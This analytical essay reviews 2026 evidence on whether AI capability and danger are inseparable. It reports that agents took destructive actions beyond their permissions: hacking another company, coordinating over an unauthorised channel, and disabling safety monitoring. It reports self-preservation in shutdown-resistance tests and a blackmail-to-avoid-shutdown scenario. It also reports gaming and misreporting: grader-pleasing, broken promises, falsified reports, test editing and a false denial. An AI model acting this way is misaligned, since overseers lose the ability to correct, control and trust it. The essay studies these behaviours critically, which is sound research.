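Carlsmith takes some comfort from how current models behave, and Yudkowsky takes very little. By the end of 2026 they had much more behaviour to argue about. Researchers had tested whether models let people switch them off and whom models try to please. OpenAI had published a series of incidents involving its own agents, and AI had solved famous problems in mathematics. If the argument is right, usefulness and danger should grow together, and people should find it hard to reduce the danger without losing the usefulness. Most of the new evidence concerns the first prediction, and very little concerns the second.

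### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the researchers told the model that running the command again would shut it down. They counted the model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

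A link between ability and danger could explain this result, but something in the companies' training could explain it equally well, because the three models come from only two companies. The models also had a reason to carry on, because they had instructions to solve the problems and, at that stage, none to allow the shutdown.

When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work lowered the figure to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2%.

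Google DeepMind researchers then clarified the request in two ways. Resistance disappeared when they told three leading models that complying meant continuing to run the command. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to keep itself running should have resisted more after hearing this, so self-preservation is a poor explanation. More likely, the models had two conflicting instructions and gave too much weight to finishing the problems.

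Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He doesn't think this is much evidence about an AI whose actions would cause a catastrophe, because the test was a single maths task with nothing at stake, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

The result fits one part of Soares's picture, because nobody gave these models a goal of staying on, yet they acted as if shutdown were an obstacle to finishing the task. But a sentence or two removed nearly all the resistance, and nothing suggests that this made the models worse at maths, which fits his picture less well. Like the airline test with the reworded policy, this is evidence against inseparability at low stakes. A 2% failure rate would still be far too high for an AI that could do serious harm, because someone who had to stop 100 such agents should expect two to carry on.

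Stronger protection might sacrifice more performance. Thorstad argues that the designs researchers have proposed for making AIs accept shutdown greatly reduce performance. He is criticising the case for catastrophe, but this point supports the competitive version of the inseparability premise.

### Whom does a model try to please?

During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers want will behave the same way as one that tries to get a high score from the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

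Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a compact way of building lists in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy used the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to include both preferences, because a model trained only on the grader's might treat it as the users' preference too. The documents never described how any AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

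The researchers measured the difference between the two copies as

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often the model used a style when it believed the grader favoured that style and the other party opposed it. R₂ is how often it used the same style when it believed the reverse. If R₁ is higher than R₂, the model followed the grader's preference over the other party's.

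They applied this test to models without safety training from four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3. Across 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little from stage to stage, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

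Coding style is harmless, but the same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

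In each case the documents said OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early model and by about 68 in the late one. The late model's 87% rate was about the same before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. But it mostly stopped lying when they led it to believe the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

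It is unclear how far this generalises, because the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. When they checked it on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but it did poorly with a model trained to please users.

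*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or its graders may have left less room for cheating, but the result counts against any claim that reinforcement learning always makes a model side with its grader.

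The quality of the rewards seems to matter. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks that a model could pass by editing the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred list style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, such as a score that the model could tamper with, and reports that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

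These findings support Soares's claim that a model can learn to pursue something other than what its developers intended, but they don't show a model seeking power. A model that tries to satisfy its grader may behave very well while the grader is observing it and rewarding the right things. But further training with the same grader can't correct what the model pursues, because it already gets the highest score.

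### Why would varied training favour reward-seeking?

A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking* describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to models. In its simplest form,

change in how common the trait is = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt at a task shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which training makes that kind of attempt more or less common, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts that show the trait succeed more often than those that don't.

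Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and each round of training makes those attempts 1.2 times as common relative to the others. Their share rises to 11.8% after one round and, if the advantage stays the same, to 81% after 20. Thinking about the grader spreads because it goes along with higher scores, even though the developers never rewarded it.

In the paper's simulation, only the quality of the actions earned reward, but traits that went along with better actions also became more common, and traits that went along with worse actions became rarer. When none of the available actions showed a trait, training couldn't change how common it was. The simulated learner was far simpler than a language model, but the last result suggests that one way to intervene is to start with a model that never shows the unwanted habit, so that training can't reinforce it.

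Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general way to measure the training pressures that make a trait common or rare. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts. If they are spread over 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts at each, which is plenty to learn the tricks of that environment. If they are spread over 10,000 environments, it gets only 10 attempts at each. In both cases, the model can practise working out what the grader will check in all 100,000 attempts, so this skill gains an advantage over local tricks as the variety of environments grows.

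*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which the average reward in an environment is

p × (reward when thinking about the grader) + (1 − p) × (reward otherwise)

and training adjusts p along with both kinds of skill. If a model starts out less likely to think about its grader, the habit can still win, but only with more varied training. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability raises the variety needed by roughly the same factor. These results assume that thinking about the grader earns more on average and carries over well from one environment to another.

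This comes closer than any other recent evidence to giving a mechanism for the inseparability premise. Developers vary the training because they want skills that carry over to new work, such as checking one's own answers, and the same variety may favour seeking reward. But studying the grader would have much less of an advantage if doing the job properly always earned at least as much. To ensure that, developers would have to build thousands of graders with very few gaps. This engineering would be difficult and expensive, but it wouldn't require a less capable model.

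### Agents that did what nobody asked

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack.

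In these cases, the agents' actions reached another company's computers. This answers one doubt about the danger premise, that useful AI might keep its search inside its task, as a chess program does. The agents' cooperation also poses a problem for Drexler's defence against collusion, which relies on designers limiting how AI services communicate.

We can't tell from these nineteen incidents how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and its list doesn't include the number of times agents did similar work without trouble. The harm was also tiny compared with the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step.

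In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio proposed a causal explanation for the year's incidents. In his account, models first learn by imitating text written by people with their own goals, so they pick up patterns of behaviour that serve those goals, including a concern for survival and control. Developers then use three kinds of reinforcement learning. Training on problems with checkable answers teaches the model to reason toward whatever counts as correct. Training on tasks teaches it to act through software and people. The third kind rewards behaviour that human raters like, but a model can also earn that reward by flattering the raters or withholding information from them.

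Bengio hypothesizes that models go on behaving after training as if they were still being rewarded, and that cheating and hiding the cheating both follow from what training rewarded. He also suggests that agents with overlapping goals gain by communicating, so they don't need to be told to cooperate. He thinks the misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them. He attributes the problem to training rather than to usefulness itself, and says a different kind of training could correct it, which he hopes to show at LawZero.

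The simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking* fits this account well. Imitation could supply a habit that appears in a few attempts, and reinforcement learning could then make it common. But the account can also explain flattery, cheating, self-preservation and cooperation, and it's hard to think of misbehaviour it couldn't explain. To test it, researchers have to compare it with explanations that predict something different.

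One rival explanation is that agents take instructions too literally or persist too long. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). If literal reading is the cause, clearer instructions should help, as they did in the shutdown study, but literal reading explains the false denial less well.

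If models are pursuing reward, their behaviour should change with what they believe the grader rewards, and in the o3 run it did. If they are acting out stories, a less dramatic setting should make the misbehaviour rarer. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The scene reads like a thriller, so the model may have been continuing the plot. Models can also recognise a test and give the answer they think the testers want, as Højmark and colleagues found in several models.

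More than one of these explanations is probably true, and none of them removes the danger. Even an AI that follows its instructions too literally is a good example of outcome search "aimed even slightly wrong". The explanations differ mainly in what would fix the problem. A company can quickly rewrite an instruction, but if the model has learned to look for whatever earns reward, the company may have to change how it trains models.

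### Long tasks and answers that people can check

The everyday record of AI at work counts against the argument. Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completes about two in five freelance projects to a client's standard. To do this, they have to get past many obstacles. If every system able to do a day's work also strongly tended to resist its users, people would see that resistance constantly, but mostly they see an agent doing roughly what they asked.

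According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that recognises the test cases or playing down problems in their work. The essay calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", meaning that models tend to cut corners from task to task without one hidden aim that connects them. This is much less misalignment than the danger premise predicts for very strong search, but customers wouldn't notice all of it, since a model that games a test produces work that looks finished.

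Good behaviour at each step can also add up to trouble over a long job. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a serious breach. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10%. Over a 30-day project it would be about 95%. An agent can therefore do as asked almost all the time and still be unsuitable for running a medicine trial alone.

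Some of the most impressive work of 2026 needed much less trust. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In early December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean had checked the main result too.

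A proof in Lean largely solves the problem of a reviewer missing one harmful plan in a hundred. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means, but they don't need to know what the model was aiming for, because Lean will reject a false proof, however persuasive it is. Ngo had guessed that the argument about harmful plans fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. This supports his guess about mathematics but leaves open his question about curing cancer.

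Results in physics are similar. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

These results are evidence against the broadest form of the usefulness premise, because they show that search can produce work of great intellectual value without going beyond mathematics or a well-defined calculation. But people chose the problems and stated them precisely, so the results don't test the parts of science that Yudkowsky thought were harder, such as designing experiments. It's also unclear whether proofs are among the *most* valuable things AI could produce. A cure for cancer would matter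 more to most people, and no program can check whether a treatment cures cancer.

A model can also use unsafe methods to find an answer that people can check. Lean checks only the proof, not what the model did to get it. The models in the shutdown study were solving maths problems, and according to Bengio, agents in the 2026 incidents had broken out of confinement to cheat on their assigned tasks. An agent could find a valid proof by taking over someone else's computers. To get the full benefit of checkable answers, people would still have to restrict what the model can do while it works.

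Developers also used reinforcement learning to train the models behind the proofs and the physics results, so these successes don't show that AI can become this useful without training on outcomes. They suggest that the work itself may need only a narrow kind of search, even if developers used a broader and riskier kind of training to produce a model that could do it.

### How did the 2023 forecasts turn out?

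In the comments on Soares's 2023 essay about long tasks and wanting, Alex Turner asked him for predictions that could prove his theory wrong. Turner had led the work on why optimal policies tend to seek power, but he didn't accept Soares's argument. Soares's essay had no dates or probabilities, so Turner offered some of his own. The table gives both sides' forecasts and how they stand at the end of 2026.

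| Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | AI can do long tasks without pursuing general goals across situations | Mostly right so far |
| Turner | 70% chance that by 1 December 2025, AI novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels from an American bookshop | No score |
| Turner | If so, 85% chance that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it | No score |
| Turner | Most real-world agency will come from scaffolds, not from the model itself | Mostly wrong |
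| Turner | By the same date, MIRI's circle will offer a new defence of its views | Right |
| Soares | As AI gets better at long tasks, it will show more wanting in the behaviourist sense | Right in a weak sense |
| Soares | What it wants need not be what its developers trained it to pursue | Some support |
| Christiano | Powerful AIs will probably want reward, or something that regularly goes with it | Some support |

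The forecast about novels was the most precise, and Turner put the chance of both parts at about 60% (0.70 × 0.85). But nobody appears to have run the contest, so the forecast remains untested. The second part had a deeper problem, because the two sides had no agreed measure of how tool-like an AI is. One participant thought that finding one was nearly the whole disagreement and would take real scientific progress. Turner said he only wanted a bet that people could judge, and suggested asking AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. A few such ratings in 2023 and 2026 would have been crude, but we could have compared them.

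Turner's predictions held up well on the points that mattered most to him. Models now do day-long tasks, and their misbehaviour still looks scattered. His predictions about scaffolds did less well. Agents still run inside scaffolds, but developers now train the models themselves to use tools and complete tasks, and agents have set up their own message board without a scaffold instructing them to. His forecast of a new defence came true in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This was easy to predict, since people usually keep defending their views whether or not the evidence supports them.

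As Christiano objected, Soares's main claim is true almost by definition if "wanting" only means steering past obstacles. A better test is whether AIs acquire aims that people didn't choose and can't easily change. The o3 study suggests that they can acquire one such aim, pleasing the grader. This result is closer to Christiano's forecast than to Soares's, because the aim came from reward across many environments and appeared on short tasks. Researchers didn't find the same aim in Olmo, so this conclusion is provisional.

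Greenblatt's optimism was conditional. He imagined an AI that worked for six months, guided by ratings of each hour's work, and never cared about the final month. He said this picture would stop applying if most of an agent's power came from large amounts of reinforcement learning. Developers have since moved a long way toward building agents of that kind.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of this evidence separates the effect of ability from the effects of other differences between models. In the o3 run, the later models had more reinforcement learning, more ability and more experience with particular graders, so comparing early and late stages doesn't show which of these made the model side with the grader. The three models that most resisted shutdown also differed from the other ten in many ways besides ability.

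To test inseparability directly, researchers would take one base model, which had learned only from text, and train copies of it in different ways with the same amount of computing. One copy would learn from examples of good work. Another would earn reward for results. A third could earn approval for each step before anyone saw the results, as in MONA. Researchers would then measure how much useful work each copy could do on long and unfamiliar projects, and how often it cheated or resisted correction. The results might look like these invented ones:

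| Training | Long projects finished | Projects with cheating or resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 20% | 1% |
| Approval of each step | 45% | 2% |
| Reward for results | 60% | 12% |

These figures would support the competitive version of the premise. Approval would remove most of the danger, but a quarter fewer projects would be finished, and many companies would refuse to accept that. If the middle row read 59% and 2%, the premise would look false for tasks of this difficulty. If it read 45% and 9%, the same rate of trouble per finished project as in the last row, the danger would seem to come from ability itself, regardless of how the model acquired it.

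The measurement would need a large sample. If an agent seriously misbehaves in one of every 1,000 projects on average, a researcher who watches 1,000 projects still has a 37% chance of seeing no serious misbehavior. The graders would also need to be realistic, because a perfect grader would hide the problem and a very poor one would exaggerate it.

The Olmo experiment comes closest to testing inseparability, because it compares versions of one model from before and after outcome rewards. But it tested whom the model sided with, and finding no change is little evidence about inseparability unless the same training also made Olmo much better at long, difficult projects. LawZero plans to train small models in its own way and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, and that comparison would include usefulness. But those models would have fewer than about 10 billion parameters, so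 they may be too weak for the projects on which the usefulness premise depends.
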